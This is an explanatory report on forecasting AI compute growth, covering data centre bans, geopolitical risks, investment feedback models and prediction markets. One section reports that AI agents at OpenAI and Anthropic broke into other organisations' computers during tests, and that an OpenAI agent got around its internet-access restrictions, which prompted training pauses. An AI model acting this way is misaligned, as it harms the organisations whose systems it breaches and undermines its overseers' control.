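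Opposition to data centres grew quickly in the United States during 2026, mostly over electricity prices and the size of the sites. The number of local moratoriums (temporary bans) had passed 500 by November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). That number is a poor measure of the bans' effect, because many cover places where nobody plans to build.

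Estimates of the affected capacity depend on how strictly "affected" is defined. The largest figure below is from Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. The next two are from a SemiAnalysis audit described in Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), and the last two are from Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026).

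| What the estimate counts | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Plans in nine states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause | 158.6 GW |
| Projects in areas with a moratorium | about 21 GW |
| Projects that those moratoriums will probably delay | 2.3 GW |
| Delay from a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 | 1.5 to 3 GW |
| Delay if pauses last another year | over 10 GW |

SemiAnalysis checked local data centre moratoriums project by project. A moratorium usually stops a local government from accepting new applications, so it can't delay a data centre that already has its permits. It also has no effect if it ends before the developer needs approval, or if the developer would have been waiting for equipment anyway. Michigan had 45 moratoriums but almost no planned capacity exposed to them.

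The 2.3 GW is about 6% of the 38 GW of US capacity that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027. It would power enough GB200 chips to match about 2.8 million H100s, which is more computing capacity than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The loss would be serious for one laboratory but small for the industry, and most of the capacity is delayed rather than cancelled.

The SemiAnalysis figure leaves out Texas, which has the most planned capacity. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, paused approvals of large new connections in August 2026 while it audited the requests. The state's environmental regulator stopped issuing permits for data centres in September and resumed on 17 November. ERCOT's pause was to continue at least until its audit report and a state meeting in mid-December. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium from January until the legislature passes protections for residents.

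Rystad Energy thinks even an extra year of pauses would have a limited effect. About half of the US capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, and only 16% of the planned capacity that Rystad Energy expects still needs approval. The extra year would leave the country with about 170 GW installed at the end of 2029, 7 GW less than otherwise, and slow construction delays far more capacity than that.

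New financial conditions may have a longer-lasting effect than the bans. In Virginia, according to Rystad Energy, developers who sign contracts from January 2027 will have to commit for 14 years and post up to $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt. For a 1 GW data centre, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 5% of a typical construction and equipment cost of $30 billion. This is probably too expensive for speculators without customers, though hyperscalers can afford it.

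Regulators can also stop a project without banning data centres. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, and Google halted work on two sites in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Courts can overturn approvals that developers already have. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the county's December 2023 rezoning for Digital Gateway, a plan for up to 37 data centres, because the county had not given residents proper notice.

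If some states turn data centres away, developers may build in other states or abroad. President Trump threatened in November to put "a tremendous tax" on US companies that build AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details, and only Congress can impose taxes. If such a tax became law, state bans would reduce total capacity more, because companies would have fewer other places to build.

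### Safety pauses in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Forecasting models based on chips and electricity don't account for such pauses, because they assume that a company will use the compute it has.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some work without stopping all development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

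OpenAI paused again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press reported that the pause covered training of OpenAI's latest models and that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

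A two-week pause can delay progress by about two weeks at most, unless staff lose track of the work or restarting is difficult. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a two-week delay would make it about 8% shorter than otherwise until the company caught up. The August pause probably had a smaller effect, because OpenAI could use the idle chips for other experiments. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

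The evidence that the pauses delayed products is clearer than the evidence that they slowed research. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra on schedule, and its run rate did not grow in the two months to November, though competition could also explain that. METR's assessment found faster progress at Anthropic over the year to October 2026, but its measure is too coarse to detect a few weeks of partial interruption.

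Forecasters could account for pauses by reducing the time they assume chips are available. Suppose a laboratory has a 30% chance each quarter of an incident that stops its main training for four weeks. It then loses an average of 1.2 of the quarter's 13 weeks, or about 9% of its training time. The chance of an incident may rise as agents become more capable, so past pauses could be a poor guide to future ones.

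Some company leaders want a more deliberate slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed in principle, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. These statements have not yet committed any company to train less.

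Safety laws have so far not required developers to pause. New York's RAISE Act, which applies to developers of the most capable models, takes effect in January 2027, about a year after the governor signed it. Requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents take staff time but hardly change the amount of compute. A law that required government approval before a large training run could delay each such run by the length of the review.

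### Forecasting policy

Forecasters can start with how often similar policies have taken effect. Only a few per cent of bills introduced in the US Congress become law, but bills that have already passed one chamber with support from both parties become law much more often. The Senate's permitting bill is one of these, and the president supports it.

Executive announcements may also take effect late or not at all. The AI Diffusion Rule never came into force in practice, and the H200 decision produced no shipments for at least five months. A forecaster can split such a policy into steps and multiply the chances of each. If the final rule has a 90% chance of appearing, licences then have an 80% chance of following, and China then has a 40% chance of admitting the chips, the chance of large sales is about 29%, even though Washington has announced its approval.

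Forecasters can use known deadlines to tell when a forecast should change. The House has to pass the permitting bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, or the bill will have to start again under Democratic majorities in both chambers. The US–China tariff truce lasts until 10 January. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have until about 17 February to get licences, and the Texas legislature's session ends on 31 May.

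Rules that look permanent can also change with the people in charge. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the remote-access rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested he might let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once newer chips have overtaken them.

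The last step is to give each possible outcome a probability and a size:

expected delay = sum of (probability × delay)

This example for Texas uses Rystad Energy's figures for the size of each delay, but the probabilities are invented. It assumes a 40% chance that there is no new pause and 1 GW is delayed nationwide, a 45% chance that a pause until September 2027 delays 3 GW, and a 15% chance that pauses lasting another year delay 10 GW. The expected delay is 0.4 + 1.35 + 1.5 = 3.25 GW, almost half of which comes from the least likely outcome.

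### Taiwan and the Iran war

The same calculation shows why an average is a bad summary of a rare disaster. The probabilities and delays below are invented. The Taiwan figures cover five years, and the Iran figures are what someone might have estimated in April 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz had been mostly closed to shipping for over a month.

| Outcome | Probability | Delay to compute growth | Contribution |
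|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan: no serious disruption | 90% | 0 months | 0 |
| Taiwan: blockade stops chip exports | 8% | 9 months | 0.72 months |
| Taiwan: war destroys the factories | 2% | 48 months | 0.96 months |
| **Taiwan: expected delay** | | | **1.68 months** |
| Iran: shipping resumes soon | 60% | 0 months | 0 |
| Iran: strait stays closed for many months | 35% | 1 month | 0.35 months |
| Iran: wider war, or a crisis in Asia | 5% | 24 months | 1.20 months |
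| **Iran: expected delay** | | | **1.55 months** |

The expected delay of 1.7 months from a Taiwan crisis is an average over very different outcomes. Most likely, there is no crisis and no delay. If war destroyed TSMC's factories, the world would lose most of its capacity to make and package advanced AI chips, and a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years to build. Existing chips would keep running, so AI services could continue while the growth of compute nearly stopped. Investors might withdraw money at the same time.

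Nobody can estimate the 2% from past cases, because there has been no comparable event. Raising it to 4%, with the difference taken from the first row, would increase the expected delay to 2.6 months. Forecasters should therefore present the disaster scenario separately from the main forecast, so that readers can assign the disaster their own probability.

Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) examined how the war could affect chipmakers' energy and helium supplies, without giving probabilities. The war had blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas supply and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. TSMC could easily afford higher energy prices, because its electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. The Gulf also supplied a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use for cooling, but chipmakers could probably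 outbid other buyers.

Data centres use more electricity than chip factories, but power is a small cost for data centres that are already running. Electricity for an H100 costs roughly $1,000 a year at US prices, while renting the chip out earns over $15,000. A 70% rise in electricity prices would take about 5% of that revenue. Epoch AI thought higher prices might stop some planned projects in Europe and Asia, while US gas prices had stayed stable.

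Epoch AI rated funding from the Gulf as the most exposed input. Gulf investors put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, and a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz would cut the oil income that funds this. Data centres in the region were also at risk. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, describes Iranian drone strikes on two Amazon sites in March, though he doubts they ended the region's AI ambitions. Epoch AI concluded that even a long closure would probably not derail the growth of compute, because total AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year.

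Oxford Economics' *US/Israel war with Iran puts AI supply-chains at risk* (2026) likewise found only modest effects by April but warned that they could get worse. Forecasts of AI capex rose during the rest of the year, which fits Epoch AI's judgement.

But Epoch AI explicitly excluded a dramatic escalation, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected 1.55-month delay in the invented example. In such an escalation, AI companies could lose several inputs at once. Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* describes how higher energy prices could raise inflation and interest rates just as investors became more cautious, leaving AI companies short of money as well as fuel.

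The two risks in the table may also be connected. Manara Magazine (2026) notes that the United States moved missile interceptors from South Korea to the Middle East during the war, and argues that Taiwan and China may now doubt American security guarantees. If so, the war could have made a Taiwan crisis more likely, even though it did little direct damage to AI's supply chain.

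## Economic models in which investment responds to AI progress

Better AI raises revenue, revenue pays for compute, and more compute improves AI. A blockade or power shortage that leaves AI companies with fewer chips therefore also leaves them with less to sell, and so with less money for chips later. Forecasts that treat chips, power and money separately miss this connection. Several models put this loop into equations, and their results differ widely. In one, the best policy for 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI. A calculation from September 2026 suggests that AI doesn't yet speed up its own research enough to keep progress accelerating without more chips. Including the revenue from better AI could change that result, provided factories can supply the chips.

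### The loop in three equations

This is a minimal version of the loop, with invented numbers:

capability = √compute

revenue = capability^b

next year's compute = 2 × revenue

All three quantities start at 1. The factor of 2 stands for outside investment and cheaper chips. The exponent b measures how strongly revenue responds to better AI. It is 2.4 in the strong case below and 1 in the weak case.

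| Year | Compute (strong) | Capability (strong) | Revenue (strong) | Compute (weak) | Capability (weak) | Revenue (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Compute doubles in the first year in both cases, so a forecaster who extrapolated from that year would predict 8 units in year 4. The equations give 12.5 with strong returns and 3.4 with weak ones. Growth speeds up if the product of the two exponents (0.5 and b) is greater than 1, and slows down if it is less than 1.

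The loop also amplifies shocks when returns are strong. If a shortage halves compute in year 2, compute in year 4 is 63% lower with strong returns and 16% lower with weak ones.

### From a fixed budget to one that responds

In early forecasts, investment did not respond to AI progress. In *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it might take to train an AI system that transforms the economy, and when someone would pay for it. She assumed that, however profitable or useful AI turned out to be, the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this amount would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

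Her figure for 2025 was about right. At the chip prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu consider plausible, Grok 4's training would have cost between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Spending may now be ahead of her projection of $1.4 billion for 2026. If OpenAI puts half of its $50 billion compute budget into R&D and a tenth of that into final training runs, it will spend $2.5 billion on those runs, though perhaps for more than one model.

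Cotra's path covers only the final training run, so its match for 2025 is little evidence about the rest of the boom. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute that year. A forecast of chip demand based on the cost of one training run would have been far too low.

In the model from Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), investors spend more once AI can automate a noticeable share of work, and AI that automates research speeds up improvements in chips and software. Compute can therefore grow much faster than it would on a fixed path with the same starting assumptions.

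### How GATE works

*GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, extends the loop to the whole world economy. It has three parts:

- The AI development module converts investment into effective compute, which counts better software as if it were more chips. The money can buy chips, factories and data centres, or pay for research into hardware and software.
- The automation module converts effective compute into work. Training compute determines what share of tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
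- The macroeconomic module combines human and AI labour with ordinary capital, such as buildings, and with resources that nobody can produce more of, such as land. People consume part of the output and reinvest the rest, some of it in AI.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, praised its distinction between hardware and software improvements. Suppose a company owns 100 chips and buys 20 more. If the new chips are twice as fast, it has the equivalent of 140 old chips. If the new chips are no faster than the old ones but better software doubles the speed of all 120, it has the equivalent of 240.

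GATE has no separate investors with their own profits. A single planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment, so as to maximise:

present value = sum of (consumption in year t ÷ (1 + discount rate)^t)

The planner gives up consumption today whenever this adds more, after discounting, to consumption later.

Adjustment costs, which apply to both compute and ordinary capital, make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion, so they discourage the planner from investing everything at once. In an invented example, $100 billion might buy $95 billion worth of working data centres if spent over five years, but only $60 billion worth if spent in one. In the model, the planner can still expand faster by paying more, whereas a real chip factory takes years to build at almost any price.

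### Why GATE recommends $25 trillion

In GATE's default simulation, the optimal AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year, and that AI could capture much of this by doing all their work. Bringing full automation forward by even one year could therefore be worth tens of trillions of dollars, enough to justify enormous spending.

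In GATE, output can grow more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. The remaining tasks hold growth back, as economists often expect, but the effect is fairly weak at the model's default settings.

To make the results more realistic, Potlogea and Ho first assumed that AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, which hardly changed the investment for 2025. They then added a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, which reduced the investment to about 15% of world output, or roughly $16 trillion. By comparison, UBS forecasts AI capex of $1 trillion for 2026.

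Potlogea and Ho don't know why the gap is so large. Investors might fear regulation or high taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will become cheap enough for physical work. They also accept that GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho consider its default forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, were also surprised by it. Even so, Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little in AI.

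Physical supply is another reason to doubt the $25 trillion. A 1 GW AI data centre costs about $30 billion, so a tenth of the $25 trillion would have paid for more than 80 GW in a single year, whereas all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW. Memory makers had already sold out of high-bandwidth memory, so most of the extra money would have raised prices. The size of the possible reward in GATE is a reason investment could keep growing for a long time, but the model's investment figures are not usable as a capex forecast.

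### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over AI research. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's model expresses this milestone as an amount of effective compute, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, estimates in three ways.

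The original method used METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The second anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The forecasters trust it most, although it is harder to measure than time horizons. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

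months left = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, put present uplift at 2, its doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. These values imply that an Automated Coder will arrive in 21 months, in May 2028. If present uplift were 1.2, the date would be May 2029. That figure is the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards. With present uplift at 2 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest, the date would be November 2027. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that uplift at Anthropic was probably above 2, because its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI.

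Revenue is the third anchor. It has risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks:

revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

The forecasters extend this curve to the revenue they think a company with an Automated Coder would earn. The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so the formula implies tenfold annual growth. They expect growth to slow, so they use five- to sevenfold instead. Anthropic's 47% rise in the third quarter of 2026 equates to 4.7-fold a year, slightly below their range.

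This model uses revenue to help estimate how close AI is to the milestone, not as a source of funding. Compute follows a separate forecast, which the project had not updated since December 2025. In August, Brendan, one of the forecasters, expected more capex than he had in December. The model also leaves out any help from AI in designing or producing chips, which could speed up progress.

Kokotajlo found the forecast more convincing because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the parameters for all three, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The update acknowledges that its authors may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing.

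In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland's median date for an AI that can do all parts of AI research moved from about 2030 to 2027. Lifland's colleagues also expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, while thezvi thinks the chance is below 50%. The METR report was the biggest reason for the change, so much of the new forecast depends on METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli's analysis puts AI's share at less than half.

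### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues derive their condition for self-sustaining acceleration (progress that keeps speeding up without more compute or human researchers) by multiplying the strength of each link in the loop:

return to research × research gained from better AI × capability gained from better methods > 1

The first term is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so this term is about 1. The third term is about 6.5, meaning a tenfold improvement in methods adds about 15 points to the ECI. The second term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which gives their threshold of 15% more research productivity per ECI point.

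Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the whole loop a strength of about 0.56.

Changing one input can reverse the result. If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggests, the strength rises to about 1.2. If the engineers were only twice as fast instead of four times as fast, it would fall to 0.28. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so a value below 1 seems more plausible. But they expect the strength to increase as AI improves.

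Their calculation leaves out revenue. They derive a second condition that includes it by adding up the strength of three loops: AI improving its own research, revenue funding training compute and data, and revenue funding research compute. They have not yet estimated this second condition.

The AI Futures Project's figures allow a rough estimate of the strength of the loop through training compute. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 15 points, and a 15-point gain has coincided with a tenfold rise in revenue. If companies spend a constant share of revenue on compute and chip prices don't rise, the loop has a strength of about 1. If revenue instead grows five- to sevenfold per 15 points, the strength is 0.70 to 0.85. Adding the 0.56 from AI's help with research to this lower range gives a total of 1.26 to 1.41, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

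That is probably an overestimate, because better AI was not the only reason revenue rose. Companies also found more customers and used more chips to serve them. More importantly, revenue buys fewer chips when supply is short. If higher prices halved the effect of revenue on compute, the total would fall to between 0.91 and 0.98, just under the threshold. A shortage of memory or power could therefore keep the loop from sustaining itself.

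The feedback could also be strong for some abilities and weak for others. AI may become very good at tasks that a computer can check, such as making programs run faster, without becoming much more useful to paying customers. Research would then speed up without revenue growing any faster.

Acceleration can also end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Improving it further can save at most another $5 million, so progress slows until AI can also improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts.

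A recent acceleration therefore doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed the change to models trained to reason step by step. METR's evidence of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is more relevant, but the company's chip supply was growing throughout. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the size of the speed-up was hard to determine, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

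### If compute investment stops growing in 2028

Suppose that compute purchases rise 2.2-fold a year until 2027, and that companies then spend the same amount every year while each dollar buys 30% more compute annually. The world's stock of compute would still grow about 1.7-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2030, instead of about 2.2-fold a year.

The compute-only model of time horizons implies that progress would slow in proportion. The other models allow more to change. The answers below follow from how each model works and are not published simulations:

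| Model | After investment levels off | What decides the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Progress slows to the pace set by cheaper chips and better methods | The assumed rates of both |
| Davidson | Progress slows, unless AI already does much of the research | How much AI has automated by 2028 |
| GATE | Automation and economic growth slow, which leaves less to reinvest | Returns to research, and how much the remaining tasks limit output |
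| AI Futures Project | A long delay, unless AI can already do the research itself | Whether automated researchers arrive before 2028 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Progress continues but loses speed, unless the loop's strength exceeds 1 | How much each gain in capability speeds up research |

In GATE, something outside the model would have to cause the halt, because the planner would want to invest far more. Better software can't fully make up for the halt. Potlogea and Ho note that software efficiency could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000%.

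The AI Futures Project's answer depends mostly on when automated researchers arrive. Its November forecast has them arriving before investment levels off. They would still need chips, and since August the model has included the time needed to train a new AI before a better method becomes useful. If automated researchers were instead due in 2030, two years of slower compute growth would delay them further.

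A halt would be much more serious if new methods help mainly in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two formulas, in which A is the quality of methods and T is training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 100, each formula gives 10,000. If research then raises A to 1,000 while T stays at 100, capability rises to 100,000 under the first formula but stays at 10,000 under the second. In a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, methods for the initial stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones, which supports some dependence on scale. The difference may partly reflect researchers' choices, since they had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed supply of compute while compute was growing quickly. They might find more such methods if growth stopped.

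Researchers have measured some of the deciding parameters much better than others:

| Parameter | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Capability gained from more compute | About 15 ECI points per tenfold increase; the best measured |
| Yearly improvement in methods | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold, depending partly on the size of the models |
| Research gained from better AI | Mostly surveys of employees |
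| Whether AI labour can replace experiments | One study, with inconclusive results |
| Share of research spending that goes to running AI | No public data |
| Revenue gained from better AI | A trend at leading companies, mixed with other causes of growth |

The missing spending share matters because it may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Companies could publish such figures without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would help show how much a halt in compute growth would slow progress.

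## Expert panels and prediction markets

Expert panels, public platforms and betting markets collect people's judgements of how likely an event is. Forecasters use them for events whose timing nobody can calculate from past data, such as a government restricting chip exports or investors losing confidence in AI. These judgements have been too cautious about what AI systems can do. Few forecasts of power or compute can be checked yet, so their accuracy is largely unknown, and some public ones come from only a dozen people.

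### Who makes the forecasts

An expert panel regularly asks specialists the same kinds of questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. For many questions, they give median, 25th and 75th percentile forecasts, and they explain their reasons in writing.

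The Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s and 1960s, also relies on chosen experts. They give estimates and reasons over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing what the others wrote.

Superforecasters qualify by their past accuracy rather than their expertise. Most ranked in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The Institute asks superforecasters, experts and members of the public the same questions.

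Anyone can join an open platform such as Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities into one forecast. On a money market such as Kalshi, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 62 cents implies a probability of roughly 62%. Unless the market pays interest, the price understates the probability of distant events. If an event has an 85% chance of happening in four years and a buyer could earn 5% annual interest elsewhere, the contract is worth only about 70 cents today.

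RAND compared a Delphi group's forecasts with an online crowd's on how soon China will be able to make advanced lithography machines, a question about chip supply. The Delphi group was slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). Some of the forecasts were for 2030, so RAND can only have checked the earlier ones. A single topic is also too little evidence to prefer either method.

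### Forecasts of power, investment and compute

The first two forecasts below are from Murphy and colleagues, and the third is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The fourth and fifth are from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, and the last is from Metaculus' *In 2029, will a single AI training run consume as much electricity*.

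| Question | Forecasters | Central forecast | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of US electricity in 2030 | Expert panel, 2025 | 7% | about 1% |
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide in 2030 | Expert panel, 2025 | $260 billion | $130 billion in 2024 |
| World capacity of hyperscale data centres at the end of 2030 | Expert panel, late 2025 | 92 GW | 36 GW in 2024 |
| Will a US developer train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027? | RAND crowd, January 2026 | 85% | 81% a month earlier |
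| Will a developer elsewhere do so? | RAND crowd, January 2026 | 56% | 55% a month earlier |
| Will one training run in 2029 use as much electricity in a month as a city of 100,000? | 10 Metaculus users | 63% | – |

The electricity forecast agrees with estimates from other methods. Seven per cent of US consumption is about 280 TWh a year, or an average load of 32 GW. If AI data centres use between 48% and 80% of their capacity on average, they would need 40 to 67 GW of capacity, which falls within the 30 to 80 GW that Epoch AI expects.

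The investment forecast covers much less than total AI spending. It uses an Our World in Data series that counts only certain private share deals and leaves out data centres, chip factories and companies' own research. This is why the panel's forecast of $260 billion for 2030 can be far below the $1 trillion of AI capital spending that UBS forecasts for 2026.

For hyperscale capacity, superforecasters expected 86 GW and the public 83 GW. All three medians are inside the IEA's range of 62 to 108 GW. The survey used the IEA's definition, so many respondents probably started from its projection, and their agreement adds little independent evidence. Plans have also grown since the survey. BloombergNEF raised its forecast of US capacity in 2030 by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026, to 118 GW (*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026), and most of that increase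 came after the panel answered. The forecast covers all US data centres, not hyperscale sites worldwide, so it doesn't show that the panel was wrong.

A median also does not show how much experts disagree. Across the questions where Murphy and colleagues measured uncertainty, about half the variation came from experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and half from differences between experts.

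The Metaculus figure of 63% looks much too low. A city of 100,000 people needs about 0.14 GW at average US consumption. Leading training runs already used a little over 0.1 GW in 2025 and, at past growth rates, would have passed the city's level in 2026.

Another small crowd, of 24 Metaculus users, did worse at predicting how much more compute the largest model from a non-authoritarian country would use in 2030 than the largest from an authoritarian one. Their median was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 5.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁶. If the largest run takes 10²⁹ FLOP, as Epoch AI predicts, even the top of the range would mean that the two models' compute differed by less than 0.3%. Some of these users probably made their forecasts years ago and never updated them.

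### RAND's question about 10²⁷ FLOP

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) has a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP and a deadline of June 2027. When it opened in September 2025, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the threshold. On the long-run trend, training compute doubles every five or six months, so a US developer should have reached 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025, well before the deadline.

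A forecast of 85% seems low by comparison. RAND planned to settle the question using a developer's statement or an estimate by Epoch AI, so part of the remaining 15% may reflect the chance that a developer passes 10²⁷ FLOP without either source confirming it.

The 56% for developers outside the United States seems high. A two-month training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 780,000 H100s at 25% utilisation and 16-bit precision. Their combined computing power is more than half of what Huawei could have built from its stockpiled memory. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the number of chips, but few companies outside the United States could spare even that many.

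The forecasters will probably never receive a score for this question. RAND has closed the platform, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive contains scores for only 298 of the 409 questions it published.

### How to write a useful question

"Will power hold back AI?" is a poor forecasting question. If data centres open six months late but AI companies still double their compute, people could reasonably answer either yes or no. A useful question names a measurable quantity, a source for the answer and a deadline. These two would be better:

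- By Epoch AI's figures, how many gigawatts will be running on 31 December 2027 at the US data centres that it listed a year earlier as due to open in 2027?
- Will Nvidia's annual report for the financial year ending in January 2028 name a shortage of electricity as a reason for lower sales?

Answers to the first question would show how much capacity was late for any reason. The second question is specifically about power, but its answer depends on what Nvidia chooses to disclose. Together they cover more of the original question than either does alone.

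*Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) breaks broad scenarios for US–China relations into quantities that a crowd can forecast, such as trade between the two countries and the size of US defence grants for AI. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) explains that this is done because crowds forecast specific near-term events well but struggle with the large questions that interest policymakers.

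Good Judgment Open's *As of 18 December 2026, how powerful will the largest announced frontier* is a good example of precise wording. Forecasters predict the planned power of the largest US data centre, and the question specifies which column of Epoch AI's dataset will contain the answer and what time of day staff will look it up. The starting figure was 3,328 MW, for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. But because the question is about planned power, a developer could change the answer with an announcement.

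The source meant to resolve a question can also disappear. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find that a model had used at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The crowd gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, probably because President Trump had that day revoked the order that required companies to report such models. Question writers can reduce this risk by naming a second source in advance.

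Policies are especially hard to define. On Metaculus, 145 forecasters collectively gave a 30% chance that the US or EU would restrict data centres' access to the grid before September 2026. Texas's grid operator paused approvals of large connections that August. This should count only if "US" includes a state's grid operator and a temporary pause is a restriction.

Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The Institute first misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then changed the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). An expert who answers 23% could be certain that most of the panel will not choose "rapid", so the answer is not a probability of rapid progress.

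### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

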